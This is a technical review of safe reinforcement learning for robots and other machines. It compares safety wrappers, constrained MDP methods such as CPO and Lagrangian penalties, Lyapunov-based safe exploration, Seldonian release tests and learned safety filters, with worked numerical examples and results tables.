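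Learners trained with all three changes reached a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training, but each step took five times as long to compute, so they needed about twice the computing time in this simulator. On a real drone, reducing steps matters more than reducing computing time because it means less flying. Part of the gain came from the choice of starting states, since the ordinary learners also had to practise from some states from which no controller could recover. Hamilton and colleagues had criticized earlier comparisons for giving only the protected learners easier starts. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the change in starting states separately and used the same starting states for every final evaluation.

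Violations during training did not reach zero because the filter had soft limits, like the one on Tearle and colleagues' model car. For the flights with a real Crazyflie, the learners trained in a more detailed simulator with added noise and random changes to the drone's dynamics. There, the filter with a weight of 1 reduced the share of training steps that broke a limit from 47.7 to 6.3 percent. Even hard limits would not have given a full guarantee, because the filter's disturbance bound was about 0.05 and the largest measured model error was 0.13. On the real drone, over five flights each, policies trained with the filter and a weight of 1 averaged 316 points out of 375. Policies from ordinary training averaged 264 without a penalty and 312 with one.

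### The filtered decision process

Experiments like these cannot establish whether a wrapper must leave the learner worse off in the long run. Oh and colleagues answered this question with a proof about an ideal wrapper.

They start from a Markov decision process with transition probabilities P, reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times its value. A policy is acceptable only if it avoids the failure set with probability one. As in Alshiekh and colleagues' argument about shields, the filtered decision process counts the wrapper φ as part of the environment. When the learner proposes action a in state s, the next state and reward follow

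P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The proof needs these assumptions:

- The maximal safe set is not empty and includes its own boundary. The states, actions, probabilities and rewards also meet some technical conditions that make averages well defined.
- Every training run starts in the maximal safe set.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
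- A wrapper that meets both of Hsu and colleagues' conditions for an ideal one exists and does not change over time.

The first assumption is stronger than it looks, because an action is safe here only if every possible next state lies in the maximal safe set. If arbitrarily strong gusts of wind are possible, however improbable, most machines have no safe set.

As with shields, the machine then never fails during training, and learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees as long as they explore enough. The main new result is that if a policy scores within ε of the best possible score in the filtered process, running that policy through the same wrapper gives a score within ε of the best safe policy's.

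The proof compares two equations for V(s), which here means the highest expected discounted reward from state s, not the safety margin of earlier sections. In the filtered process,

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

For a planner who has no wrapper but considers only safe actions,

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

Suppose the car can accelerate, coast or brake, and only braking is safe. If braking is worth 5 points, the planner's maximum is 5. In the filtered process, the wrapper turns all three proposals into braking, so each is worth 5 and the maximum is again 5. In general, the wrapper returns only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged, so as a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. Both maxima are therefore taken over the same actions, and the two equations are the same.

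An equation of this form has only one bounded solution, because applying the right-hand side shrinks the largest difference between two candidate solutions to at most γ times its size. So the best achievable scores are equal. Running the learned policy through the wrapper produces the same actions as in the filtered process, so the policy keeps its score.

*FAITH* restates this result for robots with many state variables, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to games between two robots. If both robots have perfect wrappers and training reaches an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy, then neither could gain by switching to another safe policy. The guarantee does not cover an opponent that ignores safety. In a simulated game, two four-legged robots each tried to reach the other's end of a small field, and a robot lost at once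 if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Policies trained and tested with the same learned wrapper won more often than those from eight other safe learning methods.

### What the Safety Gymnasium tests add

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In one task, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal among four pillars, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They trained SAC with two wrappers, both based on neural networks. One wrapper directly estimated whether the current state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback controller, and accepted the action if the robot came almost to a stop within 100 steps.

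Across five seeds per task, the simulating wrapper had no violations during training. The other wrapper had some, but fewer than either unwrapped SAC or constrained policy optimization, an algorithm that limits the expected number of violations. Final scores with either wrapper matched or exceeded those of the unwrapped methods. On the circle task, the simulating wrapper led to faster learning and a clearly higher score than any other method. Oh and colleagues think this is because an unprotected learner often hits the wall when it drives fast, while the wrapped learner spends its time on useful laps.

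These results show that a good wrapper need not hurt performance, but they do not test the theorem's equality, because neither wrapper was perfect and nobody knows the score of the best safe policy on these tasks. The count of zero violations covers only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps spent training the task policy, not the two million simulated steps spent learning the wrapper's fallback controller.

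### How a policy can be both optimal and dependent

The theorem and the docking results can both be true of the same policy because of action aliasing, in which the wrapper turns different proposed actions into the same executed action. If the wrapper turns every proposal into braking, a policy that proposes to accelerate scores as well as one that proposes to brake. The theorem assumes that the wrapper stays in place, so it allows the learner to settle on either policy. If the wrapper is removed, the policy that proposes to accelerate crashes.

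The theorem also describes what happens with unlimited training, whereas Hamilton and colleagues trained their docking learners with PPO for about a million steps. In two dimensions, learners that kept the wrapper shown in the table docked about as often as the best unwrapped ones. In three dimensions, learners with the same kind of wrapper but no penalty succeeded only 50 percent of the time, even with the wrapper on.

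A penalty for corrections breaks the tie between proposals. In theory it doesn't reduce the best achievable performance, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out, because an optimal policy can propose the safe action and never be penalized. In practice, random exploration near the edge of the safe set triggers the wrapper, so a large penalty can steer the learner away from the best path, as may have happened in Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid world. This may also be why the drone's score fell from 214 to 202 as the penalty weight rose from 1 to 100.

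### When a conservative wrapper lowers the best possible score

More training cannot make up for a wrapper that blocks the best safe route. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 100 points for delivering a parcel, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It can reach the delivery point in 5 steps through a narrow aisle or in 12 steps by a detour. The aisle leaves 20 cm of room on each side, and the robot never drifts more than 10 cm, so both routes are safe. But the designer has set the disturbance bound at 30 cm, so the wrapper blocks the aisle.

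The best safe policy uses the aisle and earns 100 × 0.9⁵ = 59 points. With the wrapper, the learner can reach the goal only by the detour, which earns 100 × 0.9¹² = 28 points, however long it trains. The proof still holds if "safe actions" is replaced with "actions the wrapper permits", but it then guarantees only the best policy among those the wrapper permits. If the detour had been the shorter route, the same conservative wrapper would not have lowered the score the learner could reach.

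The loss can persist even after the designer measures the drift and corrects the wrapper's bound. The robot may still take the detour, because it has no experience of the aisle and its training gave it no reason to try it.

One wrapper in the docking study, which used projection with a simulated fallback controller, was much worse than this. In three dimensions it intervened on practically every step. Policies trained without a wrapper but with a penalty for speeding docked in 80 percent of runs on their own, but in only 3 percent with this wrapper on. Three ways of training with it gave average scores that were identical to four decimal places, almost certainly because the wrapper was choosing the actions. Someone who saw results only for wrapped learners might have blamed the learning algorithm.

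### Can the wrapper come off after training?

Training with a wrapper sometimes produces a policy that no longer triggers it. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trains a learner to choose both a command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save computing and communication but leave less time to correct mistakes. When the researchers switched off the wrapper and its penalty during training, the average interval became 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter across three simulated machines, and two of the machines also strayed much further from their targets. The experiment removed the wrapper and the penalty together, so the benefit could come from either.

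They then trained SAC on a quadrotor with twelve state variables, for which the fallback controller had no proof of stability. The trained policy triggered no interventions in any test, including tests with the mass changed by up to 30 percent and with thrust disturbances, so removing the wrapper would have changed nothing in those tests. But a learner trained with an adaptive penalty instead of a wrapper had equally long intervals and no violations, so the wrapper was not essential to this result. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO benefited most from a wrapper, but Haroon and colleagues found that it learned badly with one on the pendulum. They attribute this to the large penalties given for rare events, which off-policy methods can handle better because they reuse old experience.

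In other cases, the learner is unsafe once the wrapper is removed. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of simulated robots with SAC, using a control barrier function as the wrapper. Without it, the robots collided in 98 percent of episodes. The learner had overvalued unsafe proposals because the wrapper had turned them into safe actions with good results. It also had almost no data from near-collisions, since the wrapper had prevented them.

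Their method handles these problems separately. To avoid overvaluing unsafe proposals, the learner uses implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only actions in the data, and the data contain only the executed safe actions. To cover near-collisions, the computer generates artificial states in which robots are close to each other or to obstacles, computes the wrapper's action in each, and trains the policy to copy it, so no robot has to enter those states.

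The copying error limits how unsafe the policy can be. Suppose a barrier function h lets a robot approach an obstacle at a speed of at most αh, and the learned policy exceeds this speed by at most ν. Gadipudi and colleagues proved that h then never falls below −ν/α for robots that set their speed directly. With α = 2 per second and an excess of at most 0.1 m/s, a robot can cross its safety margin by at most 5 cm, so a margin of 10 cm prevents a collision. The error does not build up over time, because the permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer.

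Training measures only the average error over the sampled states. That average can give a limit on the probability of a collision only if the sampled states cover the ones the robots visit.

Policies that used only nearby sensor readings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a wrapper, so the 95 percent upper bound on their collision rate is 0.17 percent in scenes like those used in training. Policies trained with the same method but given a view of the whole scene collided in 7 to 8 percent of episodes in the most crowded setting. *CBF-RL* (2025) had tried a simpler remedy, training a single robot with both a wrapper and a reward based on the barrier condition. That robot could still reach its goal without the wrapper, but one trained with the wrapper alone did much worse. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied the combination of wrapper and reward to three robots among four obstacles,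 up to 44 percent of episodes ended in collisions, even when the robots used only nearby sensor readings.

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, trained a policy to race a simulated car by copying an expert controller that sometimes left the track. The usual way to make such a policy safer is to add a penalty for unsafe actions to the training objective, but a penalty leaves a compromise. If the expert drives at 12 m/s where only 10 m/s is safe, minimizing

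(v − 12)² + λ(v − 10)²

gives v = (12 + 10λ)/(1 + λ). This is 11 m/s for λ = 1 and 10.2 m/s for λ = 10, and it stays above 10 for every finite λ.

Cao and Borrelli instead alternate between imitating the expert and staying safe. After each step towards the expert's actions, the policy takes several steps towards the nearest actions that a wrapper would allow. Under certain conditions, gradually increasing the number of these safety steps brings the policy's actions on the training states as close to the safe range as desired. After training, the car races without a wrapper.

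| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Copying the expert's corrected actions | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Copying with a penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The theory does not explain this result, because racing does not meet its conditions. Only 6 to 7.5 percent of the states in the safety steps needed a correction, and most of the change these steps made to the policy was on states that needed none. The improvement seems to come from the training data. The policy collects part of this data itself, by driving while the expert labels the states it reaches, so safer driving early in training apparently led to safer examples later. When Cao and Borrelli trained new policies by plain copying on the data from an alternating run, 3.6 percent of episodes had a violation, compared with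 31 percent on data from an ordinary run.

Even so, one episode in a hundred had a violation, whereas running the expert through the wrapper removed all of the expert's violations and added only about 0.05 seconds per lap. Cao and Borrelli call a wrapper at deployment "a sensible fallback", because their guarantees cover only the training states.

Removing the wrapper is most attractive when the wrapper is hard to run at deployment. Gadipudi and colleagues' wrapper needs the position and proposed action of every robot in the team. For twenty robots, it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available. The learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication. A policy trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight.

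When the wrapper can stay in place, the designer can adapt the learner to it. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) further trains a humanoid's existing movement policy behind a wrapper that stays in place, and gives the policy a compact description of the wrapper's current constraints as an extra input. The wrapper is then less independent of the learner, because the policy needs information that only a wrapper can supply.

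## How do other safe reinforcement learning methods meet the three requirements?

Engineers can also make a learner safer without a wrapper, by changing how it learns. According to Krasowski and colleagues, most research on safe reinforcement learning has the learner pick up safety from experience. These methods are attractive mainly because many of them don't need a dynamics model, which a wrapper must have to guarantee anything.

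### Limiting the average cost

The most common approach is the constrained decision process, which adds a second score, the cost, to an ordinary Markov decision process. The reward measures how well the machine does its task. The cost measures how unsafely it does it, for instance with one point for every step in which a robot touches an obstacle. The learner has to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

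where J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the expected discounted reward and cost of an episode under policy π, and d is a limit that the designer chooses.

The limit applies to an expectation, so it permits failures. Suppose a crash counts as 1 toward the limit and ends the episode, and the limit d is 0.01. Without discounting, a policy that crashes in 1 percent of its episodes meets the limit. If each episode fails independently, the chance of at least one crash in 100 episodes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, d would have to be about 0.0005, and confirming that a policy meets that limit would take about 6,000 episodes without a crash.

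An average also doesn't show how the cost is distributed across episodes. A limit of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 250 in every tenth episode and none in the others. For this reason, Oh and colleagues reject the approach for safety-critical machines and treat their own problem as the limiting case in which the permitted cost is zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets d to zero for ten constrained algorithms and reports the probability of a safe episode alongside the reward. But a limit of zero is only a goal, because a learner that starts with no model still has to incur some cost to learn what causes it.

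### How the algorithms enforce the limit

Lagrangian methods turn the cost into a penalty with an adjustable weight ν, called a multiplier. The learner maximizes the reward minus ν times the cost, and after each update the algorithm changes the weight to

ν_{k+1} = max{0, ν_k + α(J_C(π_k) − d)},

where α is a step size. The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's average cost is 65 and α is 0.01. The weight then grows by 0.4 per update. If the learner needs a weight of 4 before safe behaviour pays, the robot stays over the limit for ten updates.

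The method is therefore guaranteed to meet the limit only once it has converged, as *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) pointed out. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update. Then it learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the weight could increase. Starting with a weight of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed weights were worse. The four-legged robot incurred very high costs with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

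*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses one cause of this instability. The penalized objective is linear in ν, so the exact best response is zero when the policy is under the limit and the largest permitted weight when it is over. The paper's method avoids jumps between these extremes, and it met the limit on mean cost in all six test settings.

Achiam and colleagues' own algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), enforces the limit at every update. It uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change that raises the reward most while keeping the estimated cost within d. A trust region, which caps the average change in the policy's action probabilities at δ, keeps these estimates reasonably accurate. If no change within the trust region meets the limit, the algorithm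 uses that update only to lower the cost.

For an exact version of this update, they proved that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, caused by the new policy's choice of action. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most one point, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound gives no information once ε exceeds 0.07.

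CPO did much better than this bound in all of Achiam and colleagues' simulations, holding the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) says that CPO ensures each policy update is safe, and Achiam and colleagues say the same in places, but this overstates what they proved. For CPO itself, they proved only the bound above, which lets a policy exceed the limit, and the limit still applies only to average cost.

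### How well constrained methods work now

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trained seven safe learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, 24 settings in total. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and the cost limit was 25 per episode. The table shows the results for five of the safe methods and PPO. The last column counts the settings in which each method had the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limit.

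| Method | How it handles cost | Settings within the limit | Settings with the best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjustable penalty weight | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | trust region | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | penalty weight with a smoother adjustment rule | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 14 | 3 |
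| PPO | ignores it | 3 | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method but rarely earned a high reward, and no method was best in every setting. A setting counts as within the limit if the final policy's average cost is below 25, so individual episodes can still contain violations in the 23 out of 24 settings that met the limit.

These figures also leave out what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured this separately for four methods on the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average but also broke the limit most. On a task where a humanoid had to run without speeding, its average excess over all of training was more than the limit itself. Three of the four methods went over the limit while learning that task, though all four ended within it. The newest algorithms also learn by making mistakes. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*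 (2026), the share of episodes with a violation is highest at the start of training on two tasks, then falls quickly and stays low.

Constrained methods therefore do not provide high confidence in Fisac and colleagues' sense. They are not independent of the learner either, because a policy is safe only if the learner has learned to avoid costs. The multiplier is at least easy to move between algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues added it to PPO and soft actor-critic, and neither version was better overall. CPO, by contrast, replaces the learner's entire update rule.

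A constrained method interferes with the learner by lowering the reward it can reach. It doesn't intervene in the usual sense, because nothing overrides the learner's actions. PPO-Lagrangian lost much more reward when Tomilin and colleagues tightened its limit from 25 to 15 than it gained when they relaxed the limit to 35.

A constrained method is the better choice when no usable dynamics model is available and a failure does little damage, or when all the training takes place in a simulator. It also suits quantities whose average matters, such as energy use or wear. A wrapper that checks one action at a time is poorly suited to enforcing a monthly electricity budget. Not needing a model would be most valuable for robots that learn from camera images, but constrained methods are still weak at learning from images. Tomilin and colleagues found that on five of the eight tasks, none of the methods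 they tried learned anything useful from images, and neither did unconstrained PPO.

### Expanding a known safe region

Model-based safe exploration starts with a controller that works in a small region and enlarges the region as data come in. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, describe the region with a Lyapunov function v(x), which is zero at the target state where the machine should settle and positive everywhere else. If the controller lowers v at every step from every state in the set where v(x) ≤ c, the machine cannot leave the set and eventually settles at the target. Control engineers call such a set a region of attraction.

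Suppose a robot should hold a target position, and let v(x) = |x|, where x is its displacement from the target in metres. The model predicts that the controller reduces the displacement to 0.6x in one step, but the prediction may be wrong by up to 0.2x² because the model is accurate only near the target. In the worst case, the next displacement is 0.6|x| + 0.2x², which is smaller than |x| only within 2 m of the target. If new measurements halve the possible error to 0.1x², the region in which v is certain to decrease extends to 4 m.

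Berkenkamp and colleagues get the error bounds from a Gaussian process, as Fisac and colleagues did for their quadrotor. In each round, the computer

1. adjusts the policy and finds the largest region in which v is sure to fall under that policy;
2. picks the state and action inside the region about which the model is least certain;
3. drives the machine there, takes a measurement and updates the model.

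The method comes with a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no measurement in any round takes the machine out of the true region of attraction. An idealized version also learns, after finitely many measurements, about every state and action that it could reach safely given the remaining uncertainty. The safety guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost because it covers the whole of training. It requires a suitable Lyapunov function, a limit on how abruptly the machine's behaviour can change from one state to the next, and error bounds that contain the true error.

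They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. But to speed up learning they set the error bounds at two standard deviations, so the stated probability holds only for each state separately, as with Fisac and colleagues' 95 percent intervals. The method also checks the region on a grid, so it is practical only for machines with few state variables.

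The certificate covers one policy at a time, so a learner that updates its policy in some other way gets no guarantee until the computer certifies the new policy. The method does allow any exploration strategy inside the region, with the current policy as the fallback controller at the edge, so it contains something close to a wrapper. But it confines the machine to states from which it returns to a single target, which rules out a car that should keep lapping a track. Fisac and colleagues also objected that this kind of analysis addresses stability, not limits on the state. A drone inside its region of attraction could still hit the floor on the way to its target unless the designer keeps the whole region clear of the floor.

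Recent methods scale better but give weaker guarantees. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. The method needs no Lyapunov function, but it does need a cautious policy that already meets the cost limit, which a designer can train in a simulator or from old data. During an episode, the computer adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes its proposed action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the learner may act when the estimate is 3, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 5.

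In SOOPER, the learner practises inside the learned model, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would step in. The learner then receives, as its final reward, a low estimate of what the cautious policy would go on to collect, so it benefits from avoiding a takeover only if it can do better itself. SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over five training runs and again stayed within the limit.

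This is probably the closest of these methods to a wrapper, and the race car is better evidence than a simulated pendulum. Its theorem guarantees with high probability that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, but not that the car never hits a tyre. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees for particular states as future work, along with learning without resets between episodes.

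Methods that keep the Gaussian process still depend on how well it is set up. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) attributes most of its remaining violations to poorly chosen parameters. With narrower error bounds, its simulated robot reached the goal more often but also had more violations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws many possible versions of the dynamics from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is close to the true dynamics. The experiments had good results but used far fewer samples than the proof requires, so its guarantee does not apply to them.

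Safe exploration suits slow machines with few variables, a known safe operating point and expensive data, such as process plants. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a controller learned to manage the water levels in three tanks over about 2,000 seconds while keeping them within the permitted 45 to 87 percent. The test was mild, because even without the safety layer one level fell only to 44.8 percent. Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods in general when the errors and disturbances have no fixed bounds.

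### Testing a policy before its release

Seldonian algorithms, which *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) introduced, put the guarantee at the end of training. The designer defines a function g that is positive for an unsafe policy and chooses a probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

Pr(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two. It trains a candidate policy on the first part and uses the second only for a final test. From the test data it computes an upper bound on g that is correct with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test needs separate data because training compares many policies on the same data, and some of them will look safe by luck.

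Suppose 400 test results have an average of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, and δ is 5 percent. The upper bound is −0.05 + 1.65 × 1/√400, or about 0.03, so the algorithm rejects the candidate even though it looks safe on average. With 1,600 results and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is about −0.01 and the candidate passes. The calculation needs no dynamics model. It assumes only that the results are independent, that they come from the conditions the policy will face, and that there are enough of them for their average to be roughly normally distributed.

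In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the preferred ones. The researchers used one set of comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and another to train a cost model for harmfulness. They then trained the language model to maximize the reward under a deliberately strict version of the cost limit, so that it would be more likely to pass the final test.

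In 30 trials with δ = 10 percent, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would give a 95 percent upper bound of 9.5 percent on the failure rate, just below δ. But each trial used a resample of the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials give no evidence that the test catches unsafe ones. In another experiment, with one run at each of five increasingly strict limits, the new method met all five, while an earlier method without a final test missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts and rated the new method's more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

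The guarantee covers the model that the algorithm returns and does not limit what the model does during training. This hardly matters for a language model if no user sees the answers it writes during training. But a car trained the same way could crash repeatedly during training, and the guarantee would still hold if the final policy passed the test.

Even for the returned model, the guarantee covers only the average cost. If 99 answers in 100 have a cost of −1 and the other has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the model meets a limit of zero. The costs also come from a learned cost model, which may misjudge an answer. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee assumes the same kind of prompts before and after release, while real users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. Returning "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, but the designer may then use an older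 model that has passed no test.

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends such tests to learning on a live system. Before deploying each new policy, the algorithm estimates its safety from data that the previous policy collected. This protects the system between updates, but a policy very different from the last one is hard to assess because the old data contain few of its actions. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of tests. If each test has a 1 percent chance of passing an unsafe policy, 100 releases can again bring a 63 percent chance of at least one mistake. A designer can avoid this by dividing a fixed total error probability among the tests, as Feng and colleagues did with their safety budget.

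The final test works for a candidate from any learning algorithm, so it is partly independent of the learner, but it can only accept or reject the candidate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that someone else has trained, whereas a wrapper corrects such a policy one action at a time. A Seldonian algorithm is the better choice when training does no harm, when nobody can write down the dynamics (of a conversation, for instance), and when someone has to decide whether to release a finished policy.

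### The methods compared

| Method | High confidence | Independence from the learner | Minimal intervention | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety wrapper | at every step, during and after training, while its assumptions hold | yes for safety; learning speed and scores vary | changes single actions; conservative if its safe set is small | dynamics model, safe set or fallback controller |
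| Constrained decision process | average cost only, often over the limit during training | no | no overrides, but a strict limit lowers the reward | cost signal |
| Gaussian-process and Lyapunov exploration | high probability throughout training, if the error bounds hold | no; it must certify each new policy | confines the machine to a region that grows with data | rough model and a small safe region to start from |
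| Seldonian algorithm | high probability that the returned policy meets its limit; none for exploration | partly; it can test any candidate but not correct it | none during training; may reject the result | representative test data |

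## What happens when the wrapper itself must be learned?

For many of the machines that most need a wrapper, nobody can compute the safe set exactly. Grid-based solvers reach their limit at about six variables. The four-legged robot in *Winning a Won Game* has 36, and the angles and speeds of a G1 humanoid's 29 joints alone make 58. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents a wrapper for a simulated racing car that takes 133 numbers as input, including tyre slip, the curvature of the track ahead and the position of the nearest opponent. Cameras are harder still, because a 64 × 64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers and nobody can write equations for how they change as a robot moves.

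The equations are often unavailable for other machines too. The forces on a walking robot change abruptly whenever a foot lands, and a commercial racing simulator outputs the next state but not the calculation behind it.

A neural network is a formula with many weights that gives a value for any state. Training adjusts the weights until the formula fits a large set of samples, and this requires neither a grid nor equations.

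### Learning the value function by trial and error

The network usually estimates Q(x, u), the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it takes action u now and the safest actions afterwards. If the car starts 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s and accelerates towards it in two bursts, Q is 0.59 m for the first burst and −0.86 m for the second. With Q, the wrapper can rate a proposed action without a dynamics model. It allows the action if Q is high enough and otherwise switches to a fallback controller, often a second network trained to pick the action with the highest Q.

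The recursion that gives V on a grid doesn't work well for training a network. Suppose the car is parked 5 m from the wall, so its true value is 5, but the network's estimate is 3. The recursion takes the smaller of the present margin, 5, and the estimate for the next state. If the car stays parked, the next state is the same, so every update returns 3. A grid solver avoids this by starting with V equal to the present margin everywhere, but a network starts with arbitrary values and makes new errors as it trains.

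In 2019, Fisac and other colleagues solved the problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The update, for a machine without disturbances, is

Q(x, u) ← (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max_{u′} Q(x′, u′) },

where l(x) is the present margin and x′ the next state. The first term contains only the present margin, which is a measurement, so it pulls the estimate towards reality. The second is the old recursion, with the network's own estimate as the value of the next state. One can read γ as the probability that the run continues after this step.

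With γ = 0.9, each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the parked car's estimate goes from 3 to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, then to 3.38, and so on towards 5.

Discounting also gives less weight to distant failures. The car at 9 m and 10 m/s is certain to crash, and its true value is −1. At ten steps a second, the exact solution of the discounted equation for this state is +3.8 with γ = 0.9 and −0.3 with γ = 0.99. A wrapper trained with the lower factor would therefore classify this car as safe even if its network had learned the exact solution. Designers usually raise γ towards 1 during training, but each update then removes less of the error. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update that converges without moving the boundary of the computed set.

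Another weakness is that each update carries information about a failure back only one step. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use the worst margin over a random number of steps, often dozens. They trained networks in simulation to predict when a G1 humanoid's walking controller would fail, then tested the predictions on a real robot while people pushed it or threw balls at it. The network trained with the one-step update rated as safe 45 percent of the states that led to a loss of balance and 72 percent of those that led to a failure in the ball test. The new method reduced these figures to 20 and 31 percent.

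In simulation, the new method's error rates on the same two tasks were 0.2 and 6 percent. Even a network trained directly on the outcomes of simulated runs misjudged 20 and 23 percent of the unsafe states on the real robot. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the gap between simulation and reality, which a better update cannot close. Such error rates would be far too high for a wrapper, but Chen and colleagues used their networks only to give warnings.

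### Learning the line between safe and unsafe actions

Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, skip the value function. What a wrapper finally enforces is a limit on actions, so their network outputs the limit directly. For each state x it gives a vector a(x) and a number b(x), and the wrapper permits the actions for which

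a(x) · u ≥ b(x).

The boundary between permitted and refused actions is called a discriminating hyperplane. It is a point if the machine has one control, a line if it has two and a plane if it has three. At 10.99 m and 10.2 m/s, the car must brake at 2.1 m/s² or more, so a = −1 and b = 2.1. If the car can also steer, the boundary is a line, and the wrapper changes an unsafe command to the nearest permitted one.

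A control barrier function also gives such a boundary, but the designer has to find the function and needs a model to turn it into a limit on actions. The hyperplane method needs neither the function nor the model. It assumes that actions enter the machine's equations linearly, but the designer doesn't have to know those equations.

The network can learn in two ways. If a safe set is available, the computer samples thousands of states inside it, tries several hundred actions in each, holds each action for a short time and records whether the machine is still in the set. The network then learns to distinguish the actions that keep the machine in the set from those that don't. In two of the experiments, the training penalty for allowing an unsafe action was five or ten times the penalty for blocking a safe one. Without a safe set, a version of PPO learns where to place the boundary by collecting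 rewards for steps within the limits. The algorithm has to break the limits to find them, so this training should be done in a simulator.

In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the version trained from a safe set had no violations on three tasks. The version trained with PPO had some, but far fewer than PPO-Lagrangian. Neither wrapper needed retraining for a new task. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 16 state variables, the PPO version did only about as well as PPO-Lagrangian. Lavanakul and colleagues observed that the running policy led the robot into situations unlike those the wrapper had been trained on.

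An exact wrapper works with any learner because it is correct in every state. A learned wrapper is less independent of the learner, because it is reliable only near its training data and the learner's actions determine which states the machine reaches. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) trains a wrapper for a robot hand on top of one finished policy, so its training data comes from the states that this policy produces. A different policy may reach other states and need a different wrapper.

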